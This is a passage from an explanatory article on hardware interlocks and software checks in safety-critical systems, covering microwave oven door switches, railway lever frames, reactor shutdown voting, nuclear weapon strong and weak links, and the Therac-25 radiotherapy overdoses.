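# Hardware interlocks and software checks in safety-critical systems

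## What an interlock does and how it differs from a software check

An interlock is a device that makes a dangerous action physically impossible unless a stated condition holds. Every microwave oven sold in the United States must have at least two. They are switches that cut power to the magnetron, the vacuum tube that produces the microwaves, when the door opens. Microwaves heat body tissue in the same way as food, and *Microwave Ovens*, a consumer page from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists skin burns and cataracts as the effects of high exposure. Cutting the magnetron's power is the oven's safety function, meaning the specific action that prevents one kind of harm.

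A software check has the same purpose as an interlock but is a test within a program, meant to stop a dangerous command before the machine carries it out. For example, the program reads a sensor on the door and leaves the magnetron off if the door is open. Engineers have had to choose between interlocks and software checks, or combine them, in railway signalling, nuclear reactors and radiotherapy. Developers now face the same choice with AI systems that run programs or make payments on someone's behalf.

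### The oven door

In a microwave oven, mains current reaches the magnetron through a high-voltage transformer. The interlock switches are in series with the transformer's input, so current flows only while all of them are closed, which requires the door to be shut. O'Reilly's *Consumer Electronics* explains that with a switch in that position, dirt in a relay further along the circuit cannot start the oven while the door is open.

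A series switch can fail dangerously in one way, when its contacts stick or weld together and stay closed as the door opens. To guard against this, the monitor switch is connected across the supply instead of in line with it, and is closed when the door is open. According to one manufacturer's service instructions, *Door Interlock Switches*, the monitor switch opens before the interlock contacts close when the door is shut, and closes after they open when the door is opened. It therefore closes onto a live circuit only if the interlock contacts have stuck, and the resulting short circuit blows a fuse. The oven then won't work until somebody repairs it.

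The US regulation *Microwave ovens* (21 CFR 1030.10) requires ovens made after October 6, 1971 to have at least two working interlocks. At least one must be impossible to operate with any part of the human body or with an object that has a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres, and the manufacturer must either conceal that interlock or block its action whenever someone can reach it. For magnetic switches, the rule specifies a test magnet, strong enough to lift 4.5 kilograms, that must not trigger the interlock from outside. No single failed component may disable all the interlocks. The oven must also have a monitor that disables it if a required interlock fails, and the interlock's failure must not disrupt the monitor. A fuse is the usual way to meet this last requirement, though the rule does not mention one.

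The FDA's *Guide for Preparing Reports on Radiation Safety of Microwave Ovens* (1985) also asks each manufacturer whether it has deliberately defeated a monitored interlock to confirm that the fuse blows. When a fuse blows in use, Panasonic's *When the 10A fuse is blown* requires replacing both latch switches, the monitor switch and a power relay as well as the fuse, presumably because the surge that blew the fuse may also have passed through their contacts.

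An oven without such switches relies on a program. A sensor on the door sends a signal to a processor, and the program stores the signal as a value. When someone presses start, the program tests that value and, if the door is closed, sends a current to a relay, an electrically operated switch that connects the magnetron. Every step has to work. The program may act on an old reading or freeze with its output still on, and the relay may weld shut and stay closed even when the program correctly cuts the current.

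*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard vocabulary for such a chain. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a programming mistake. An error is the incorrect internal state that follows, such as a stored value of "closed" for an open door. A failure is a departure from correct behaviour that can be observed from outside the machine, in this case microwaves with the door open. A software check can catch some errors before they turn into failures, but it runs on the same machinery that produced them. The series switch acts at the last step, on the current itself, so the program's stored value does not affect it.

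### How safeguards fail

The safe state of a system is a condition it can stay in without causing harm. For an oven this is "off", and for a train, in Bloomfield and Rushby's example, it is a halt. Not every machine can reach a safe state so easily, since an aircraft in flight cannot just switch off its engines. A design is fail-safe if loss of power or a broken part leads to the safe state. The series circuit is fail-safe against a power cut or a snapped wire, because either one stops the magnetron. It is not fail-safe against a welded contact, which is why the monitor switch exists.

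Letters from the FDA to oven manufacturers give real cases of failure, and between them they cover the three kinds that matter most here.

A random failure comes from wear or breakage and affects individual parts at unpredictable times. Robert Britain's *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector* describes an oven in which a bare connector worked loose, touched the next terminal and welded itself there. The interlocks had not broken, but current now reached the transformer without passing through any of them, and the oven ran with its door open. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the FDA concluded that the incident was isolated. Hardware and software can each cover gaps in the other. The current in this case still came through the timer, so a program that cut the timer's output whenever the door opened would probably have stopped the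 oven.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design or specification and recurs in every copy under the same conditions. Britain reported in another letter that, on a few models in the FDA's laboratory, a technician could adjust the safety switches so that the interlock contacts stayed closed permanently. Every oven of such a model had the same weakness, and inspecting one sample for worn parts would not have revealed it. The FDA's *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring* (1980) describes a related case in which three ovens in consumers' hands had run with the door open because someone had wired them wrongly. Several factory workers had also received accidental exposure during tests. The wiring error happened on the assembly line, but the design allowed it, and the agency asked for terminals that make it physically impossible to swap the critical wires.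 All software faults are systematic, because a program does not wear out and each copy contains the same mistakes.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. In one case, a laboratory worker used a household microwave oven to heat corrosive chemicals, and the vapour attacked the switches. In a letter giving the FDA's account, Edwin Miller reported a fractured spring in the primary interlock, a detached silver contact in the secondary interlock, and a brittle spring in the switch that monitored them. Both interlocks conducted permanently, and the monitor switch could no longer close to blow the fuse, so the worker received a high dose of microwaves. Software played no part in the accident. All three safeguards failed because they were switches exposed to the same air. The usual remedy is diversity, the use of unlike designs for the same safety function,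 which makes one cause less likely to defeat them all.

Engineers express the quality of a safeguard as its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when it is needed. For the oven, a demand is somebody opening the door while the magnetron is running. (The standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four grades, the safety integrity levels, partly by this number.) Suppose, purely for illustration, that each interlock fails on one demand in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail together is

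1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Suppose instead that one failure in twenty has a cause, such as corrosive vapour, that disables both. Then the chance of a double failure is at least

1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000,

which is fifty times worse. Better switches would help a little. Removing the shared cause would help far more.

The probability also depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed. If one of two switches in series sticks closed, the oven still stops when the door opens, so the owner doesn't notice that only one switch is working. A monitor shortens that period only for the faults it can detect. *Door Interlock Switches* describes an oven whose fuse blows when the primary switch and the power relay both fail to open. By that description, the fuse would not blow if only one of them stuck closed.

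Failure probabilities for microwave oven interlocks are hard to find. The FDA calls radiation injuries very rare and attributes them to unusual circumstances or improper servicing. It has also received reports of ovens that appear to keep running with the door open. Neither fact gives a failure probability, because nobody has counted how many times the interlocks have had to act.

### Four questions to ask of a safeguard

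Independence is the degree to which a safeguard is separate from the thing it guards against. Four questions bring it out:

- Does the safeguard have its own sensor?
- Does it have its own logic?
- Does it have its own means of stopping the hazard?
- Can the thing it guards against alter it?

The series switch in the oven door does well on all four questions. The door latch moves it directly, so it needs no signal from the control board. Its logic is the position of a contact. It stops the hazard by breaking the current, and no instruction in the oven's program can close it. The concealment clause in the US rule applies the fourth question to people, since a child or a cook could otherwise hold the switch closed with a finger. Deliberately disabling an interlock in this way is called a bypass.

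A program that reads the door sensor and controls the magnetron's relay does badly on the same questions, and adding more checks to it doesn't change the answers.

None of the questions is about whether the safeguard is hardware, because a program can control a hardware part. Some ovens use a relay, which has a coil and moving contacts, as one of their interlocks. In Sharp's *R-501FK*, the secondary interlock is a relay on the circuit board, and a technician who finds its contacts stuck closed may replace either the relay or the whole board. Whether a relay is an interlock depends on how its coil gets current. If the current has to pass through a switch on the door, the program cannot close the relay while the door is open, so the relay is an interlock. An identical relay is not an interlock if a program output alone feeds its coil, because it closes whenever the program sends the signal,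 even by mistake.

The FDA's *Informational Requirements for Cookbooks and User and Service Manuals* (1988) allows one interlock to consist of a switch and a relay. However, a monitor circuit that contains a relay does not comply if any failure of the relay could disrupt the monitoring.

Software safeguards can also be independent. A small second computer with its own door sensor, its own contacts in the power line, and no connection to the main program would pass all four questions. Independence does not make a safeguard correct, since the second computer could still contain a programming mistake, but it does prevent a mistake in the main program from disabling the safeguard.

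### From a hardwired switch to a line of code

Various designs fall between the switch and the program. The answers below are typical, and a particular design may do better or worse.

| Arrangement | Own sensor? | Own logic? | Own means of stopping the hazard? | Can the controlling program alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired switch in the power line | Yes | Yes, the position of a contact | Yes | No |
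| Relays wired to one another | Usually | Yes, in the wiring | Yes | No, unless it feeds one of the coils |
| Fixed-function chip | Usually | Yes, set at manufacture | Usually, through its own relay | No |
| Separate safety computer | If the designers provide one | Yes, in its own software | If the designers provide one | Only through a data link or maintenance port |
| Separate process on the same computer | Rarely | Partly: own code, shared processor | Rarely | Only if the operating system fails to keep them apart |
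| Check inside the same program | No | No | No | Yes |

The safeguards in the top three rows contain no program, although a chip or a wiring diagram can contain a design mistake, as code can. The separate safety computer makes software part of the safeguard, which lets designers check conditions that no switch can represent, such as a limit that changes with speed or with the patient on the table. A separate process is a program that the operating system runs in its own area of memory. It shares the processor, the clock and the power supply with the program it watches, and usually the sensors too. In the last row, a single stray write to memory or one careless update can damage both the command and the check.

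Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "partitioning" for protecting the critical parts of a system from the rest. Designers try to keep the critical parts small and simple because those parts need the strongest evidence that they work. Oven standards now allow electronics on similar terms. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2024), a product-testing company's summary of changes to the Canadian oven standard, includes a clause that permits electronic circuits to protect against microwave leakage if a fault in them does not affect that protection. Another clause describes ovens with two independent monitored door interlocks, each of which must include a switch that disconnects the microwave generator or its main supply.

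The oven is an easy case. The dangerous condition is an open door, which a cheap switch can detect, and "off" is always safe, so a hardware safeguard involves no trade-off. Other machines lack one or more of these advantages. A switch cannot determine whether a dose is right for a particular patient or whether the shape ahead of a car is a pedestrian. A guard is a simpler component that monitors a complex one and overrides it at stated limits. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is difficult to build one for self-driving cars that does not itself rely on machine learning to perceive the road.

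The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided in hardware, and patients died of overdoses. Commercial aircraft also depend on software for critical functions, but Bloomfield and Rushby think their safety record justifies the way regulators certify them. They credit a detailed understanding of the design together with testing, and hold that testing alone could not have given enough confidence in the aircraft. These cases show that a dangerous machine does not always need a physical interlock, but also that good software is not always sufficient, so the question is when a software check alone is not enough.

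## Safeguards without software on railways, in reactors and in nuclear weapons, 1856–1980

Between 1856 and 1980, engineers protected trains, nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons mainly with levers, relays, magnets and switches. These hazards are harder to guard against than an open oven door because the safeguards must also allow normal operation. A signalman has to keep two trains apart while letting each through in turn. A reactor loses output whenever a safeguard shuts it down unnecessarily. A nuclear weapon has to stay inert in a burning aircraft but work on a president's order.

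### Lever frames

In 1855 a signalman at Bricklayers' Arms Junction in south London cleared a train for the Brighton line but had not moved the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. The train ran onto the Croydon line, and the driver got it back without serious consequences. John Saxby spent the next year working out how to prevent that mistake and patented his solution on June 24, 1856. His apparatus mechanically linked a junction's points and signals so that the position of each limited how the signalman could move the others.

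The levers had to stand side by side for this to work. According to *Principles of Interlocking*, railways first brought them together to save labour, because a man walking from one set of points to the next could look after only a few.

The locking is behind the levers. In a tappet frame, one of the later designs, each lever moves a flat steel blade with a notch in its edge. A small steel block sits between two neighbouring blades and can slide sideways, but it is too long for the gap unless one end rests in a notch. When the signalman pulls the first lever, its blade pushes the block into the notch of the second blade, which locks the second lever until he puts the first one back. The Science Museum Group's *32 lever signal lever frame* dates Saxby & Farmer's patent for an earlier type, with direct spindle locking, to 1859, and describes the rocker and tappet frames that replaced it as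 more secure. An American patent, *Switch and signal apparatus*, applies the same idea to a crossing, where the signalman cannot clear one line until the signals of the other are at danger.

Engineers set out a frame's rules in a locking table. Suppose a branch joins a main line at one set of points, with a signal on each approach. Normally, both signals are at danger and the points are set for the main line.

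| Lever | What pulling it does | When the signalman can pull it | What it locks while pulled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clears the main-line signal | Lever 2 is normal | Lever 2, in its normal position |
| 2 | Sets the points for the branch | Lever 1 is normal | Lever 1, in its normal position |
| 3 | Clears the branch signal | Lever 2 is pulled | Lever 2, in its pulled position |

The signalman can never clear signals 1 and 3 together, even though no rule connects their levers directly, because the two signals require opposite positions of the points. Three levers with two positions each give eight combinations, and the locking permits four: all levers normal, lever 1 pulled alone, lever 2 pulled alone, and levers 2 and 3 pulled together. To let a branch train in after a main-line train, he has to put signal 1 back to danger, then move the points, then clear signal 3. If he forgets the points,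 as the man at Bricklayers' Arms did, lever 3 doesn't move.

The frame responds only to the positions of levers, so a broken rod can leave the points where they were after their lever has moved. Railways dealt with this by adding locks and detectors at the points. The frame also cannot detect trains, and it restrains only the signalman, so a driver can still run past a signal at danger.

### Armagh and the Act of 1889

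The block system kept trains on the same track apart by having signalmen use the telegraph to admit one train at a time to each section of line. The line from Armagh, in the north of Ireland, did not have this system. On June 12, 1889, an excursion train of 15 vehicles, carrying Sunday-school children and others, stalled near the top of a long incline. Another passenger train had set out about 20 minutes after it.

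Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002) transcribes the official report by Major-General C. S. Hutchinson. The clerk in charge decided to take the train on in two parts. The train's vacuum brake worked only through an unbroken pipe from the engine, so once the last ten vehicles were uncoupled, they were held only by a hand brake in the rear carriage and some stones behind the wheels. The engine moved back slightly before starting and bumped these vehicles, which rolled a mile and a half down the incline and hit the following train. Hutchinson counted 78 dead, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and about 260 injured.

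He repeated the manoeuvre with a similar train and found that the hand brake could hold ten vehicles without stones behind the rear wheels. He concluded that the guard had not applied it fully or that a passenger had meddled with it. The hand brake, the last safeguard, had been strong enough, but it depended on the guard applying it correctly and on nobody touching it afterwards.

Hutchinson thought that an automatic continuous brake would very probably have prevented the collision, and that the block system would have made it much less severe. He did not mention interlocked points and signals in his account of the causes. Parliament nevertheless dealt with all three in the Regulation of Railways Act later that year. Its section *Power to order certain provisions to be made for public safety*, in the Irish Statute Book, let the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways,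 order a company to adopt the block system, interlock its points and signals, and fit continuous brakes to its passenger trains. The Board therefore made interlocking compulsory by ordering one company at a time, after each had been able to put its case. In March 1890, according to Hansard, the Board's president, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, told the Commons about one such order, still under consideration, for a company on whose line two trains had approached each other and stopped 50 yards apart.

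The Act required the brakes to be "self-applying" if their connection failed. On the excursion train, the driver used suction to apply the brakes, so the carriages had none if the pipe parted. In an automatic vacuum brake, suction holds the brakes off, and a parted pipe applies them in every carriage. With this system, uncoupling the ten vehicles at Armagh would have applied their brakes and kept them from rolling away.

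### Control rods and voting channels

Reactor designers used power in the same way. A reactor produces heat by a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the reaction when they are fully in the core. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the rods hang above the core from mechanisms that grip them by electromagnet. If the current stops, the magnets let go and the rods fall in within a few seconds under their own weight. A deliberate shutdown, a power cut and a broken supply wire all have the same result. (Boiling-water reactors drive their rods up from below with stored pressure, so they depend on more equipment.)

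The protection system cuts the current. It has several channels, each with its own sensor for a quantity such as neutron level or coolant pressure, and its own circuit that compares the reading with a fixed limit. A channel votes for a shutdown if its reading crosses the limit. It also votes for a shutdown if it loses power, because its relay opens without current.

Reactors commonly have four channels and require two votes for a shutdown. Requiring only one vote would let any faulty sensor stop the plant, and requiring all four would let one dead sensor prevent a shutdown. Technicians can also take one channel out for testing while the other three keep working, with two votes still required.

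Suppose, for illustration, that each channel has a 1% chance of failing to vote when it should. The reactor misses a shutdown only if at least three of the four fail. If the failures are independent, the chance is

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ = 0.00000397,

or about 4 in a million. The factor of 4 is there because any one of the four channels could be the survivor.

Now suppose, as with the oven's interlocks, that one failure in twenty (5%) has a shared cause, such as a technician who sets every channel to the same wrong limit. That alone contributes

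0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 5 in 10,000. The remaining independent failures add only about 3 in a million. The system is more than 120 times worse than the first calculation suggested.

Voting affects spurious trips too. Suppose that at any moment each channel also has an independent 1% chance of voting for a shutdown when nothing is wrong. The figures below are rounded.

| Votes needed | Missed shutdowns per million demands, all failures independent | Missed shutdowns per million demands, 5% of failures shared | Chance of a false shutdown signal at a given moment |
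|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.01 | 500 | 4 in 100 |
| 2 of 3 | 300 | 770 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 | 500 | 6 in 10,000 |

When the calculation includes failures with a shared cause, requiring two of the four channels to agree before stopping the reactor misses practically the same number of necessary shutdowns as letting any one channel stop it. Requiring two also prevents more than 98% of the false shutdowns. Assuming that the channels fail independently makes the one-channel arrangement look 400 times safer.

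Diversity would help. Some channels can measure neutrons and others pressure, and operators can have a second means of shutdown, such as injecting boron, which also absorbs neutrons. Computers later took over the voting in many plants, as they did the locking of railway signals. A programming mistake common to all the channels then belongs in the 5%.

A shared cause of failure can also lie outside the channels that signal a shutdown. In June 1980, when operators shut down a boiling-water reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama, 76 of its 185 control rods did not go in fully because water had collected in the pipework that the rods' drives discharge into. More voting channels would not have helped, because the shutdown signal had arrived.

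### Goldsboro

Nuclear weapon designers cannot assume that an accident will leave the weapon without power. In a crash, power can come from the aircraft's wiring or the weapon's own batteries.

Early American bombs avoided the problem because their crews kept a capsule of nuclear material apart from the bomb, often until the aircraft was on its way to the target. In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (1998), Plummer and Greenwood regard this as the best possible protection, since there was no complete weapon to go off. Both worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the weapons' electrical and safety systems. When a bomber carrying such a weapon crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was impossible. But inserting a capsule took time, and fear of a surprise attack led the United States to adopt "sealed-pit" weapons, with the nuclear material built in.

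Nuclear weapons now depended on switches for safety. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of accidental detonation negligible, partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before a weapon could explode. An officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports both assurances from declassified papers.

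On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its eight crew members. Each bomb had a yield of about 4 megatons, according to the National Security Archive (2022). Investigators from Sandia described what happened to the bombs in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961).

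As the aircraft tore apart, it pulled out the arming rods of both bombs, as a deliberate release would have done. In the first bomb, the generator operated and the batteries fired. The parachute opened, the timer ran to the end, and the contacts of the trajectory switch closed. But the arm/safe switch was still at "safe", where the crew had left it. The investigators concluded that the bomb had gone through its normal sequence and that this switch had prevented a detonation.

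The second bomb fell without its parachute and hit the ground before its timer had finished. When the recovery team found its arm/safe switch, the indicator read "arm". Investigators took the switch apart and found severe internal damage, but all the signs were that its contacts had never moved to the armed position. The Archive describes this bomb as virtually armed by the impact. The contacts are better evidence of how close it came to detonating, and they support the investigators' view. The indicator still matters because it shows that an impact could affect the mechanism of the kind of switch that had kept the first bomb from detonating.

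The investigators reported that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. Eight years later Parker Jones, a scientist at Sandia, wrote in a memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*). Both judgments can be true because most of the first bomb's safeguards responded to signs that it had left an aircraft and was falling. It had, so they worked as designed but gave no protection, a common-cause failure that required no part to break.

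The last switch was not a strong safeguard either. Plummer and Greenwood explain that most safety switches of the 1950s had motors that ran on an aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply, and that this voltage can quite easily reach a safety device's terminals in a fire. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense in the accident's aftermath, later said that "literally the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion.

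### From probabilities to principles

Engineers in this period calculated the chance of an accidental detonation. A 1959 Sandia study put the risk of a spontaneous detonation, excluding human error, at one in a hundred million. Plummer and Greenwood criticise the analyses of those years because some of their assumptions had no technical basis. Analysts assumed, for example, that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short to ground would disable the weapon. Neither effect was certain, and nobody had designed either as a safety feature.

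Two more bomber crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, led to formal limits on risk. Carl Walske, chairman of the committee that linked the military to the civilian weapons programme, set them in a letter that *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates to March 14, 1968. The National Security Archive summarises the standard as a risk of no more than one in a million a year for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more. Other accounts usually state it for a single weapon, as at most one chance in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million in an accident.

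These versions are closer than they look. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, or roughly one a year. If each had carried a risk of exactly one in a million, the total would have been about one in a million a year. (It would have been somewhat higher in practice, since several of the accidents involved more than one weapon.)

No laboratory could confirm such a figure by crashing weapons. In the mid-1970s, according to the Archive, Sandia's reviewers could not work out how severe some accidents would have to be to detonate a weapon in the existing stockpile. Engineers could instead make safety depend on very few parts, so that they could analyse and test those parts thoroughly and ignore what the rest of the weapon did. Plummer and Greenwood set out three principles for doing this.

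Isolation means surrounding the parts essential for a nuclear detonation with a barrier that blocks every form of energy capable of causing one. A perfect barrier would make the weapon completely safe but unusable, so the barrier needs a gate.

The gate, called a strong link, relies on incompatibility. It opens only for a signal unlike anything that wiring, fire, lightning or impact would produce. The 28-volt supply at Goldsboro was unsuitable as a signal because 28 volts was present throughout the aircraft. A strong link responds instead to a long pattern of pulses, usually 24, each of one of two types. A mechanical device checks the pulses, because designers can predict how metal parts behave in a crash better than they can predict electronics. One wrong pulse locks the device, and further pulses can neither advance nor reset it.

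Inoperability deals with accidents so severe that the barrier fails. Designers choose a component that the weapon cannot fire without, called the weak link, and make it fail early and permanently. A typical weak link is a capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators and is made of material that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fuel fire, it should fail before the strong link or the barrier does.

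A weak link gives this protection only if it gets as hot as the strong link. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation, from the early 1970s, the two were not always close together, so a local hot spot could defeat the strong link before the weak link failed. Weapons generally have two strong links in series, of different types and with different patterns. Ideally, each strong link would also have its own kind of weak link, but there was not always room.

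Adopting the principles took much longer than stating them. In 1974 Sandia's vice president Glenn Fowler signed a letter arguing that seven air-delivered weapon systems should be modified or retired. Sandia's staff supported the case with a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. By Stevens's account, as the Archive reports it, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission mostly delayed. In 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links of this kind, partly because there was no space for them inside.

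### Why no computer stores the signal

With 24 pulses of two types there are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible patterns, so a source producing random pulses would have one chance in about 17 million of opening a strong link. This figure depends on the mechanism locking up after a mistake. If it instead stayed at the same step after a wrong pulse, a random source would need an average of two pulses per step, or about 48 in total, to open the link.

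The sum does not prove safety, because accidents are not random. Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, stress that the choice of materials, the order of wires in a cable and the algorithms in a computer program all bias what a damaged system does. Nobody knows what these biases are, but that does not make the outcome random. For example, a loose contact that keeps opening and closing might produce a regular alternation much more often than chance would. The designers therefore choose an irregular pattern, which a damaged system that tends to repeat itself is less likely to produce than a random source is.

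The signal has to travel from the crew's controls to the strong link, perhaps through cables, connectors and computers. Testing all of this equipment in every kind of crash and fire would be far too expensive, and the tests would have to be repeated after each modification. Mueller and colleagues avoid this testing by requiring that nothing along the route store the pattern or hold more than one pulse of it at a time. However the equipment fails, it would then have to produce 24 correct pulses by accident to open the strong link.

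If a computer in the weapon stored the whole pattern, a single fault, such as a jump to the wrong instruction, could send all 24 pulses in the right order. The chance of sending the pattern by accident would then depend on the chance of such a fault, which nobody knows, and could no longer be taken as one in 17 million. The computer, its program and every later change to the program would have to meet the same standard as the strong link.

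A computer may still pass the pulses along, and may convert each one from a digital message into a voltage, as long as it handles them one at a time. This prevents any single software fault from being enough to operate the strong link, whatever the quality of the program. Only the device that originates the signal and the strong link that receives it need to behave predictably in an accident. The strong link holds its copy of the pattern in the shape of its steel teeth, which software can't change.

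The pattern is usually not secret. It has to be unlikely to arise by accident, and secrecy would not reduce the chance of that.

### What the designers could assume

In all these cases the dangerous event required a physical step that a designer could block. A signal moves only if its lever moves, the rods stay up only while current flows, and energy reaches the detonators only through the gate in the barrier. The designers did not have to foresee every mistake or accident that might lead to that step. They also had only a few conditions to deal with, such as the positions of three levers or a pressure above a limit, which mechanical parts and simple circuits could detect.

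They also assumed that a safe state existed and that the machine could physically reach it. This was less true than it first appears. A stopped train is safe only if it stays stopped and nothing runs into it, and the excursion train at Armagh was standing still when the danger began.

A reactor with all its control rods in still produces heat, because the products of the split atoms keep decaying. Immediately after shutdown, this heat is about 6% or 7% of full power. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the rods dropped within seconds of the first fault, but about half of the core later melted because the operators, misled by their instruments, had cut back the cooling water. The trip system had stopped the chain reaction, but making the reactor safe in the long term also required pumps, valves and correct decisions over many hours.

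A nuclear weapon comes closest to having a permanent safe state, because a melted capacitor cannot recover. However, that state prevents only a nuclear explosion. The crashes at Palomares and Thule did not cause one, but the weapons' conventional explosive scattered plutonium over the surroundings, and neither strong links nor weak links would have prevented that.

None of these safeguards depended on whether an action was wise. A signalman using Saxby's levers could still send a train safely to the wrong town. A strong link opens for anyone who sends the right pattern, so preventing deliberate misuse required other measures. A Sandia report of October 1961 recommended coded controls on the weapons and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone.

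## The Therac-25 and the removal of interlocks, 1976–1987

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Its designers relied on software for much of the protection that hardware interlocks had provided on earlier models. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25s, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses from them.

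The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Leveson, a professor of computer science, and Turner, an attorney studying under her, worked from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They found little direct information about AECL's software development and inferred most of the details from correspondence.

### Two beams and a turntable

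A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons to destroy tumours. The electrons can treat shallow tissue directly. For deeper tumours, the machine fires them at a target that converts the beam to X-rays, then passes the X-rays through a cone-shaped flattener that evens out the beam. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current that electron treatment does.

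The Therac-25 offered both treatments. A turntable moved the equipment for each one into the beam's path.

| Turntable position | Equipment in the beam's path | Beam the designers expected |
|---|---|---|
| Electron | Magnets that sweep the narrow beam across the treatment area, and an ion chamber that measures the dose | Electrons at low current |
| X-ray | Target, flattener and a different ion chamber | Electrons at about 100 times that current, converted to X-rays |
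| Field light | A mirror and a lamp for lining up the patient | None |

The high current is safe only with the target and flattener in place. Without them, the electron beam hits the patient directly, and if the magnets do not sweep it, the whole current lands on a spot about a centimetre across. A typical treatment was about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people exposed. The high-current beam could deliver many thousands of rads to one spot in under a second.

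This hazard was well suited to an interlock. Switches and simple circuits could detect the dangerous condition, a mismatch between the strength of the beam and the equipment in front of it, and turning the beam off was always safe.

### From circuits to code

AECL had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, and the Therac-20 produced X-rays or electrons. Both were existing CGR designs with a minicomputer added for convenience. They could run without the computer and kept the usual interlocks. On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the electron beam's sweep, and mechanical interlocks checked that the machine was in a safe configuration.

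AECL built a hardwired prototype of the Therac-25 in 1976, but the version it brought to market in late 1982 was entirely computer-controlled. The program turned the turntable, read its position from three small switches, set the beam and controlled whether it switched on. AECL chose not to duplicate all the older safeguards in hardware. Some hardware protection remained, including a system for cutting power after an equipment fault, but the program monitored that system and determined how the machine responded. The check on the turntable therefore used the same processor, memory and means of stopping the beam as the commands it was supposed to check.

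One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 program and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. Several tasks took turns running on the processor and exchanged information through shared variables. Nothing prevented one task from changing a variable while another was partway through using it. This allowed race conditions, which are faults where the result depends on which task accesses the variable first.

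The program could stop a treatment with a "suspend", which required the operator to reset the machine, or a "pause", which let her continue by pressing the P key, up to five times. Pauses were common, and their messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number that the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported that on some days the machine averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her instructors had told her the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

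### The fault tree of 1983

In March 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a harmful event to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts give each failure a probability, then multiply where several must happen together and add where any one is enough. AECL assigned "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 250 million. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report.

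AECL stated three assumptions in the report. The first was that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and the analysis excluded any that remained. The second was that software does not wear out, and the third was that computer errors come from faulty components or from random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. The second is true, but it rules out only random failures, not systematic ones. AECL had estimated how often the computer would break, but not how often a working computer would do the wrong thing.

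AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. That much testing could not support probabilities anywhere near that small. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her book on system safety, the software ran correctly tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and AECL mistook this reliability for safety.

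### Six overdoses

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose | Unproven, possibly the counter |
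| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Survived after surgery, with minor disability | Unknown |
| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months | Fast editing |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | More than 4,000 by the hospital's measurement, 25,000 by AECL's | Died of the overdose after three weeks | Fast editing |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose; already had terminal cancer | Counter |

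These doses are reconstructions. Clinics that later simulated the faults measured very different amounts, because the program started the beam at different pulse rates on different machines.

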